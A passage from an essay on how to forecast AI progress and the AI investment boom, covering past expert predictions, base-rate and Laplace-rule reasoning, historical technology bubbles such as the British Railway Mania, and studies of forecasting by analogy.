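The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the fullest criticism of the period, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Part of his argument was historical, because even then he could point to a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. The rest of his argument was that people use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, whereas the programs of the time followed explicit rules.

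Muehlhauser began the report expecting little from a critic of that background. He concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers had hardly answered him. But Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do and that the long-run hope lay in non-digital machines. Digital computers now cope with ambiguous sentences and recognise objects. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of his day. On that reading, Dreyfus was right about those methods, but his argument didn't establish any limit on digital computers in general.

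### What the collections of forecasts contain

Muehlhauser also tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time. He guesses that he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits he can't know, because he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years of AI had gone.

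He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the earlier failure. The 1980s boom was mostly about expert systems. So researchers promised human-level AI for less than twenty years before most of them stopped for decades, rather than continuously for seventy years.

Muehlhauser warned that the collection of published forecasts might be biased because so many come from linked groups. It has 65 forecasts by individuals: five by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 by people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 19 by others. (Muehlhauser lists 29 others, which doesn't fit his total.) The contractors who assembled the collection worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded,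 and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that the institute had created. People from another social circle might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser came across several in his own reading that the collection lacks.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had analysed an earlier version of this collection. It held 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for AI with "human-comparable cognitive performance". Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the median for a survey. A survey of 67 computer scientists therefore counted the same as one person's guess.

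The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. That distance is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work relevant now, while the forecast can't be checked until late in their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke, that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death.

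Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from misreading a spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded how a person had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. The groups are small, but the forecasts do seem to depend on who makes them, and the people most devoted to the goal expect it soonest.

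Armstrong and Sotala also thought it telling that 15 forecasts had already failed by 2012 and looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is a failure and any correct forecast is still pending. In 2012, every forecast that had come due would have failed whether human-level AI was going to arrive in 2030 or never.

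Scoring old forecasts more finely than that is hard. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives several reasons, including vague wording and missing degrees of confidence. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a program that could only do well on IQ tests would have counted. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass us, he could have meant a 10% chance or a 90% chance, and someone who gives an event a 10% chance isn't wrong when it doesn't happen.

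### What follows from "they were wrong before"

Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, before hearing what the experts think. Then the experts turn out to be very excited. How much this should matter depends on how much likelier such excitement is when human-level AI is near than when it isn't. If it is three times likelier, the rule for updating odds gives:

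```
10% is odds of 1 to 9
1/9 × 3 = 3/9, or odds of 1 to 3, which is 25%
```

A critic now objects that experts were just as excited in 1957. If this shows they get equally excited either way, the 3 becomes a 1, and the answer falls back to 10%. It falls no lower because past failures can cancel the evidence that the experts' excitement seemed to provide, but they aren't evidence against human-level AI itself.

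To get below 10%, the critic would have to show that experts are *more* excited when the goal is far away. If they were twice as excited then, the chance would drop to about 5%. Patrick Winston of MIT gave some support for this idea in 1982, when he told *Fortune* that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. If poor prospects reduce funding and researchers exaggerate to get it, then bold promises suggest that the goal is far away. But in 2026 it would be difficult to argue that a lack of funding explains researchers' excitement.

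Muehlhauser's dates allow a rough check on the factor of three. We now know that human-level AI was more than twenty years away throughout the fifty years from 1956 to 2006. Experts were excited about it for about 17 of those years, or 34%. Even if they were certain to be excited whenever human-level AI was within twenty years, the factor could be no more than 100 divided by 34, which is just under three. Counting eight years of the 1980s boom as well would lower the factor to two, and the 10% would then rise only to 18%. So expert excitement alone can justify raising the 10% to about 25% at most.

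This calculation assumes that excitement is a yes-or-no signal that means the same in every decade. In 1957 the experts were excited about a program that could tell an O from an A. Today they have far more to be excited about, and the achievements themselves are evidence that the calculation leaves out.

### Seventy years without success

The 10% was an arbitrary starting point. A rule named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace replaces it with a figure based on the field's history. The rule treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, as a trial that might have produced human-level AI. It assumes that each year has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before the field began every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

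For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* failures followed by *m* more is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years fail, given that *n* already have:

```
(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

70 years of failure, next 20 years:  71/91 = 78%
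chance of success:                   1 − 71/91 = 22%
```

Under this rule, history does count against human-level AI. In 1966, after only ten years of failure, the rule gave a 65% chance of success in the following twenty. It gives 22% today, but it would give the same figure if Simon and Minsky had never made a prediction, because it uses only the fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived. Someone who lowers their estimate because of the seventy years without success, and then lowers it again because people wrongly expected success during those years, is counting the same failure twice.

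The rule's assumptions are hard to believe. It assumes a constant chance of success each year, which makes 1974 as good a year for inventing human-level AI as 2026, despite the growth in computing power, budgets and the number of researchers. It also ignores partial progress. And its initial assumption about *p* is far too optimistic, since in 1956 it implied a 95% chance of success within twenty years, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's.

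The estimate also depends on the starting year. Counting from 1837, when Charles Babbage described a programmable mechanical computer, lowers the 22% to about 10%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images, raises it to 57%. Someone who starts from 1956 and multiplies the odds by the full factor of three for experts' excitement gets 46%. These numbers are useful mainly for showing which assumption a disagreement comes from.

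### What became of the predictions

Chess took forty years instead of ten. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* has a recollection by someone who had read about the program behind Simon's forecast and laughed, from knowing "too much about chess". (The recollection may owe something to hindsight.)

The researchers of the 1950s were also wrong about what a victory at chess would mean. Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that those researchers thought anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue won largely by examining an enormous number of positions, and it couldn't do anything except play chess.

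It is harder to say when the forecast about music came true, because critics differ. By the 1990s the composer David Cope had a program that wrote pieces in the style of Bach, and one audience mistook its work for Bach's. The forecast about psychology still hasn't come true.

The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years, though few people outside algebra had heard of it. If that theorem counts as important, Simon was again off by a factor of about four. Multiplying the twenty years that Good allowed in 1959 by four gives 2039, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

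Nobody can say that of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It has consequences across number theory and carried a prize of a million dollars, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

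Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct. They checked that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independently written checking programs (Lean community, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. Rubinstein has also started a guide for human readers, which is 265 pages long and unfinished.

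Simon said that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, but Alpöge guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between that work and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results fit Simon's wording better, though none is as famous.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can date. They distinguished *grind*, which can be achieved with money and hard work and is fairly predictable, from *insight*, which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. They took the problem's age as a hint that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. Laplace's rule is consistent with this. At the start of 2026, the rule put the chance of a proof that year at about 0.6%.

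One surprise doesn't refute a rule that allows for surprises, and many old problems remain open. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, only that September. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before. The chance of a solution in any given year had evidently changed, and nobody could have learned that by counting the years of failure.

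Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people now wonder whether the proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. The chess precedent is a reason for caution, but a weaker one because IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess, while Anthropic did not build Claude only to do number theory.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Experts have also dismissed things that then happened. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which argues for very long odds, concedes that history abounds with experts who called flight or spaceflight impossible shortly before somebody managed it. It then sets the failed promises of AI against them, including self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016. Both lists are genuine, and a writer can make either case by choosing between them. (Self-driving cars have since moved to the other list.)

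Pessimistic claims about AI can also become outdated, and some have done so faster than Bar-Hillel's verdict on machine translation. In April 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions, self-driving cars and housekeeping robots as long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder to build than many people expected. That was a fair description of the past, and housekeeping robots are still hard to build, but ChatGPT came out nineteen months later.

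The best evidence of recent pessimism comes from a tournament, because its organisers recorded exact probabilities and later checked them against what happened. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

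Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions in dozens of school and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

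| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Any one of these could be bad luck, since events with a 9% chance do happen. The three outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 740 that all three would occur, and the specialists' about one in 43. Because they were linked, the real chance was much higher. A high test score also falls far short of human-level AI, so someone could underestimate the scores and still be right about the larger question.

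Both groups of forecasters did substantially better overall than educated members of the public. On climate technology they made the opposite mistake and expected more progress than there was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

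## What do many past technology booms show together?

Someone who knows of only one past boom can't tell whether its outcome was typical. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea how often booms end in busts, then learns of one that did. Laplace's rule gives a two-in-three chance that the next boom will also end in one, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 16% to 99%. If the forecaster instead knows of 200 booms, 150 of which ended in busts, the rule gives 75%, with a plausible range of 69% to 81%.

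A large collection also lets people compare booms with and without a given feature. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half of the 200 booms had paying customers from the start, and that 60% of these ended in busts, compared with 90% of the rest. The overall rate is still 75%, but 60% is the better estimate for a boom that has paying customers from the start.

Both advantages depend on the cases being independent. If one financial panic ends ten technology booms at once, those ten busts provide little more evidence than one.

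### Counting the busts

William Gildea's study *Borrowed Time* looked for buildout booms among nearly 800 technologies from three centuries. It found about 200, and three in four ended in a bust, including American nuclear power in the 1970s. The study appeared in the AI Investment Brief, a publication for professionals who follow the AI economy.

In their summary, Warren and Gildea don't define a boom or a bust, and the result depends on both definitions. If a researcher notices some booms only because they crashed, the share of busts will be too high. The median fall of 58% is also measured from the peak, which investors can identify only afterwards. An investor whose shares triple before falling 58% is still 26% ahead.

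The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided the problem of definition in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by fixing their rule in advance. They picked out every American industry since the 1920s whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. Average returns after these steep rises were not unusually low, because some of the industries kept rising. So a crash is more likely after a steep rise, but still too uncertain to predict with confidence.

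Deutsche Bank's latest Long-Term Asset Return Study tracks shares linked to 19 technologies over two centuries, from railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. According to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), the bank's researchers call it the most ambitious study of its kind and say it would have been unrealistic a year earlier. They used AI tools to help date each technology's phases and analyse thousands of listed companies.

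Seven of the 19 are in information technology. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank* reported that their shares beat the rest of the market by 10% to 28% a year in the first five years and peaked relative to it after about 5.4 years. Between years five and ten, they lost about half of their relative gains. The bank dates the AI boom from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, so on the same timetable AI shares would peak relative to the market in about April 2028.

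An investor who gives back half the gains from a boom can still be ahead of the market. Beating the market by 10% a year for five years puts an investor 61% ahead, and beating it by 28% a year puts them 244% ahead. Losing half of those gains still leaves them 31% or 122% ahead. An investor who bought at the peak, however, would end up 19% to 35% behind the market.

The bank also checks five warning signals, and AI has already triggered three of them, according to 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026). AI shares have doubled in two years, and they have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% in that time. The ratio of American share prices to average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years is also more than one and a half times its 20-year average. AI has not triggered the other two signals, which are the sector's largest companies pulling 25% ahead of an equally weighted index within two years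 and the number of qualifying companies doubling within three.

In earlier cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. According to Werther (2026) in *Achtung*, the analysts nonetheless wrote that history does not necessarily point to an imminent slump. The analysts had only 18 earlier technologies, so there can't have been many such cycles, and semiconductors, personal computers and the internet were all hit by the same crash in 2000. If the analysts chose their thresholds after seeing which values had preceded past crashes, the signals will also look more reliable than they are.

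Case studies by the asset manager Ninety One give a milder picture. In its *Capital market assumptions* (2026), shares in new technologies returned somewhat more than the market even in the second half of their adoption. Ninety One used different cases and divided the time differently. It also warns that its averages obscure what was peculiar to each episode, which is a reason to examine one episode closely.

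### The British Railway Mania

In the early 1840s Britain's best railways paid dividends of around 10% a year, about three times what the government paid on its bonds. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. Britain had about 2,000 miles of track in service when the boom began, and between 1845 and 1847 Parliament authorised more than 8,000 more.

Investors paid a deposit for each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company demanded as construction went on. This made shares easy to buy in 1845. Owning them was painful in 1847, when the company was still demanding instalments after two years of falling prices.

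Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending peaked later than share prices, at around 7% of national income in 1847, because companies were still building what they had promised during the boom.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors in the railway mania had enough reliable information to foresee their losses. The rough arithmetic is simple. A railway that spent about 40% of its revenue on running trains needed almost £17 of revenue a year for every £100 of capital to pay investors 10%. By 1850 the railways had raised about £240 million, so they needed about £40 million a year in revenue. They got about £13 million, which left a profit of a little over 3% of capital.

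Charles Darwin, the Brontë sisters and John Stuart Mill were among the investors.

The trains kept running, and Britain's railway network grew from about 6,000 miles in 1850 to more than 15,000 by 1870. People who had never owned a railway share could travel across the country in a day, partly at shareholders' expense.

Companies that survive a bust can also gain from it by buying those that fail. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a railroad-style bust in AI could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

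### What can fail in a bust

In December 2025, Adrian Cox and Stefan Abrudan of Deutsche Bank asked whether there might be several AI bubbles rather than one, and distinguished bubbles in share prices, in investment and in the technology itself (Langer, 2025, *Deutsche Bank*).

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) explains how the first two work. In a financial bubble, people buy because they expect prices to rise, their buying pushes prices far above what the assets are worth, and prices collapse when new money stops coming in. In a bubble of overbuilding, companies race to be first with a network and together build far more than anyone needs yet. American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build until investors stopped buying their bonds. Many of the companies went bankrupt, a large New York bank also failed, and the panic of 1873 followed.

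The dot-com boom produced both heavy losses for investors and a lasting technology. The Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its old peak until 2015. Telecommunications companies had laid far more optical fibre than they had traffic for. Morningstar's *AI Stocks and the New Tech Cycle* describes the period as having few winners and many losers. But the number of people using the internet rose throughout the crash, and companies such as Google and Facebook later made enormous profits from it.

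A fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that a technology has failed. A technology's success also doesn't guarantee good returns for shareholders. Evidence Investor points out that economic growth and shareholder returns are much less closely linked than most people assume, so AI could make a country richer without earning its investors high returns.

New technologies sometimes make older ones redundant. Railways did this to many canals of the early nineteenth century, and EconoFact suggests that a better kind of AI could do the same to large language models.

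The physical assets left by an AI bust might also be worth less than those left by the Railway Mania. A railway cutting lasts for a century or more, whereas chips are out of date within a few years. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data-centre campus, according to *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The buildings and power connections, which make up the other third, would last longer.

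The Fifth Generation project doesn't belong in any of these counts, because it was neither a market boom nor a bust. ICOT had no shares to buy, and its funding ended roughly on schedule. Tokyo's main share index did lose more than 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992, but the project's annual spending peaked in the middle of that crash. So we can't use the project's disappointments to predict what AI shares will do, or the median fall of 58% to predict whether researchers will reach their aims.

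### The hype cycle

Many people know the "hype cycle", a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. On this curve, expectations of a new technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise gradually to a plateau where people use the technology productively. If most technologies followed this curve, a forecaster could predict disappointment with AI and then recovery.

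In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed about twenty years of Gartner's annual hype cycle charts and found that only a handful of technologies had moved along the curve as Gartner describes. Many appeared on one chart and were gone by the next, and some that became very important hardly appeared at all.

*The Economist* used Mullany's data in 2024 to estimate that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. If both figures describe the same technologies, the fifth that complete the cycle must be the four in ten that recover, so about half of all technologies enter the trough in the first place:

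```
recover from the trough:        20% of all technologies
that is 40% of those in it, so: 20% / 40% = 50% enter the trough
never recover:                  50% − 20% = 30%
```

The other half either spread without a crisis of confidence or fade away without ever causing much excitement. The curve is most misleading at the trough, where it shows a recovery coming next, although by these estimates failure is somewhat more likely.

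Because Gartner's curve has no unit for expectations and no fixed length for its phases, two people running these tests can easily disagree about whether a technology has been through the trough. AI as a whole went through it at least once, in the late 1980s. Whether that counts as AI's trough, or whether language models are a new technology that still has one coming, depends on how we classify AI. The same question comes up in the surveys of booms.

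### Which past cases does AI belong with?

An 1866 example from the English logician John Venn shows why this is hard. An Englishman with consumption wonders whether to move to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen who live there suffer for it, while nine in ten consumptives who live there benefit. He belongs to both groups, so his chance of benefiting is 10% by the first base rate and 90% by the second. This is called the *reference class problem* because any case belongs to many classes, and the base rate changes with the class.

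The current AI boom belongs to at least three groups of technology booms. It needs a physical buildout. Many people also consider AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving and finds uses in most industries, as electricity did. And the current boom follows earlier ones in AI.

| Class | Past cases | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booms with a physical buildout | About 200 | Three in four ended in a bust | Share prices will probably fall a long way; no forecast for the technology |
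| General-purpose technologies | About 20 | They changed whole economies, usually over decades | AI will change the economy, whatever its shares do |
| Earlier AI booms | One or two | Funding fell, and other methods later replaced the leading one | An AI winter, and eventually something other than language models |

The top and bottom rows happen to give similar odds. If there have been two AI booms and both ended in winter, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that the next one will too. But with only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 99%. A winter in research funding is also a different event from a fall in share prices.

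AI's methods have changed more often than its funding has collapsed. *人工智能70年*, by 张, summarises Adrian Cox's history of AI's seventy years, which runs from symbolic logic through expert systems, statistical learning and deep learning to large language models. Cox suggests that "world models", which learn how an environment behaves, might come next. Only some of these changes followed an AI winter. Someone who groups AI with past technology booms could therefore expect language models to lose their lead without expecting AI to decline.

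The second class has a more serious defect because it includes only technologies that transformed the economy. Deutsche Bank chose its 19 technologies because they were transformative. That is fine for studying what happens to shares, but the list can't be used to estimate the chance that AI will be transformative, because putting AI in this class assumes that it will be.

People who agree that AI is transformative can still disagree about which transformation it belongs to. The economist Carlota Perez divides modern economic history into great surges of technology. As Stratechery quotes her, each surge has two periods of about three decades, the first when new technologies break into the old economy and the second when they spread across it. In her scheme, a financial crash usually comes between the two.

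Perez dates the start of the computing surge to the microprocessor of 1971. Her theory puts that surge's crash at about 2000, which fits the dot-com crash well. If AI is a late product of the same surge, the big crash has already happened and AI should spread steadily over the next few years. If AI began a new surge in the 2010s or 2020s, the big crash is still to come. Her theory can't settle which of these is right.

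The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of cases that still has reliable statistics. For AI, that class shrinks very quickly as a forecaster adds criteria. A forecaster who looks for past booms in information technology with a large physical buildout, heavy borrowing and customers already paying may find that only the telecommunications boom of the 1990s comes close, and would then be reasoning from a single case again.

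It helps to decide which outcome to forecast before choosing a reference class. The arrival of human-level AI has no reference class, because it didn't happen in any of the past cases.

### Booms that people forget

Britain also had a railway mania in the 1830s, which few people remember because it didn't end in ruin. Odlyzko describes it in *This Time Is Different* (2010) as giant, wildly speculative and, for the investors, a success. Prices fell when the excitement ended, but companies finished the lines, which were paying well by the mid-1840s.

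Investors in 1845 remembered the railway mania of the 1830s very well. The 10% dividends came largely from lines it had financed, and the people who had called railways a folly had been wrong. Investors in the 1840s relied on this one precedent and lost most of their money. The new lines were different in an important way, because companies had already built the lines with the most traffic.

Writers who list past manias to warn about AI tend to choose the ones that ended in disaster, partly because those are the ones with names. Writers who list past booms to reassure are just as selective. They point out that railways and the internet changed the world after their crashes, which is true, but they leave out technologies that never recovered, such as the passenger airship.

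A survey of nearly 800 technologies is much less vulnerable to this than anyone's memory, but it doesn't remove the problem. It can include a technology from 1750 only if some record survives, and promising ideas that attracted investors for a year or two often left none. Missing these failures would make booms look safer than they were, while missing quiet successes, like the railways of the 1830s, would make them look more dangerous, and nobody knows which error is larger.

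### Reasons to think AI is different

The AI boom is unusually large, though its size depends on the measure. AI shares made up about 37% of the value of the hundred biggest American companies in 2025 and make up about 30% now. Teleborsa reports that this is nearly 20 percentage points more than any other technology in Deutsche Bank's sample reached at its peak, except railways. Transport companies came close to 80% in the nineteenth century, but the economy was much less diversified then.

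Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to invest about 10.3 trillion dollars in American AI data centres between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, more than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms in the United States. Britain's railways took about twice that share in their most expensive year. His figure is partly a projection of what companies plan to build, and a bust would prevent much of that building.

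Commerzbank's *The AI boom and its risks* finds nothing excessive so far. The bank expects real American investment in computer equipment and software to be about 50% higher this year than in 2022. In the fourth year of the dot-com boom, such investment was 120% higher than at the start, and British railway investment rose even faster. This assessment is compatible with Van Nieuwerburgh's, because Commerzbank measures growth since 2022, when investment was already high, while he measures the whole buildout relative to the economy and looks ahead to 2032.

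The best reason to expect a different ending is that customers already pay enough to cover 143% of the yearly cost of today's data centres, by Warren and Gildea's estimate. But they add that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. Two years of such growth would raise revenue from 1.43 times today's yearly cost to nearly four times, which implies that the cost itself will nearly quadruple.

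The 143% also depends on how long chips last. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about 41 billion dollars, of which about 27 billion is computing equipment. The equipment costs about 4.6 billion a year if it lasts six years and 9.1 billion if it lasts three. If the rest of the campus lasts twenty years, the shorter equipment life raises the total yearly cost from 5.2 to 9.8 billion dollars, excluding electricity, staff and interest. An estimate of 143% that assumed six years would drop to about 76% if the equipment lasted only three.

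Some of the biggest buyers of computing power are AI companies that lose money, as OpenAI did last quarter, so their investors provide part of the revenue that pays for data centres. In the 1990s, makers of telecommunications equipment lent customers money to buy their equipment, and sales looked healthy until the lending stopped. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies have far more users than those customers had, but their spending could still fall sharply if investors provided less money.

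Until recently, optimists could also point out that rich companies were paying for the boom out of their own earnings, unlike the railways and most dot-com companies. Fortune's *Deutsche Bank on ‘the summer AI turned ugly’* (2025) reported the bank's view that markets were "more sober" than in the dot-com bubble. The difference in funding has since shrunk. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from about 97 billion dollars in 2020 to more than 400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed 800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the companies' combined operating cash flow.

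The companies increasingly make up the difference through leases, joint ventures and private loans. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements can hide who will owe what if a project fails, and that investors are exposed to a small number of tenants.

Pessimists have had to revise their views too. In September 2025 Deutsche Bank warned that the boom could not last unless technology spending went "parabolic", which it called "highly unlikely" (Edwards, 2025, *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes ‘parabolic’*). If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for 2026 is right, spending by the five largest buyers then roughly doubled in a year. The bank was probably right that the boom needed extraordinary spending, but it probably underestimated how much companies would spend.

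Its analysts now note that hardly any AI companies have gone bankrupt or had to sell themselves in distress, whereas many companies did in past shakeouts. They found that those shakeouts usually began with an outside shock, such as a recession or a shortage of credit, and they expect neither soon. A shortage of credit would matter more now than a few years ago, when the largest companies could still pay for their data centres themselves.

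## Do people forecast better when they use historical cases?

Researchers have tested whether people who look up past cases forecast better than people who only think hard about the case in front of them. The tests covered strikes, takeovers, railways and world politics. Past cases helped in most of these tests, though often not by much. They helped most when people had several cases to draw on and a fixed rule for turning them into a forecast.

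### Strikes, takeovers and a disputed dam

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts would end. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telephone company and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised conflicts that were already over and excluded answers from anyone who recognised one. Experts received a description of the conflict, no more than two pages long, and a list of three to six possible outcomes.

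Some experts just picked an outcome. Others followed a procedure called *structured analogies*. They listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted likenesses and differences, and scored each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10. They also marked which possible outcome was closest to how each conflict had ended. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome marked for the highest-scoring conflict as the forecast, whatever the expert expected.

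For the telephone company, one expert listed a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of facilities, and rated their similarity at 8, 4 and 3 out of 10. The outcome of the bank takeover, the highest-rated case, was closest to a sale at about the price offered, so that became the forecast.

| How the forecast was made | Correct | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | 28% | |
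| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| Closest analogy known only second-hand | 37% | 45 |
| Closest analogy known from direct experience | 49% | 50 |
| Direct experience, and at least two analogies | 60% | 23 |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance. Using analogies raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, but more than half the forecasts were still wrong. Part of the gain comes from the dam conflict, where 11 of the 12 analogy forecasts were right. Accuracy on the other seven conflicts averaged 39% with analogies and 29% without. Both groups did worse than chance on the telephone company conflict, and the unaided experts did better than the analogy group on the nurses' conflict.

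Experts who had lived through the conflict they relied on forecast better than those who knew of it only from other people's accounts, which is the opposite of what the Japanese version of the proverb would suggest. The result counts slightly less against the German version, because five of the 50 "direct" cases had happened to someone close to the expert, such as a wife or brother-in-law. But a gap of this size would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if direct experience made no difference. The 60% is even less certain, because with only 23 forecasts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

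Experts who have lived through two similar conflicts may forecast better for reasons other than that experience, since it wasn't randomly assigned. Length of service probably isn't one of those reasons, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer. Knowing particular past cases well seems to be what helped.

The experts were also poor at using their own evidence. In 22 cases, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the analogies that expert had just listed. These forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas the researchers' rule would have been right 45%.

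Green also tried role-playing on conflicts like these. People who acted out the two sides, without being asked to think of past cases, reached the real decision 62% of the time. Role-playing a negotiation may therefore be a better way to predict what a nurses' union will do than recalling another strike.

### Laptops and parents

Later evidence for analogies is weaker. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tried a simpler version of the procedure on two government schemes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts forecast the take-up unaided. Another twenty recalled similar schemes before forecasting, and could think of about one each.

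The average error was 8.4% smaller with analogies. That gain came entirely from one of the five questions, which asked how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join. It took three and a half weeks. The unaided experts were off by an average of 7.5 weeks, and those who used analogies by 5.1. Without that question, the average error was about 11% larger with analogies.

Five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner had an average error less than half that of the unaided group. But they were a single group, and all five were highly expert. Ten other experts, who saw a summary of one another's forecasts but weren't told to think of analogies, also beat the unaided group by 27%. Some of the dinner group's success may therefore have come from working together, although collaboration made no difference in Green and Armstrong's experiment.

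### The cost of a tram line

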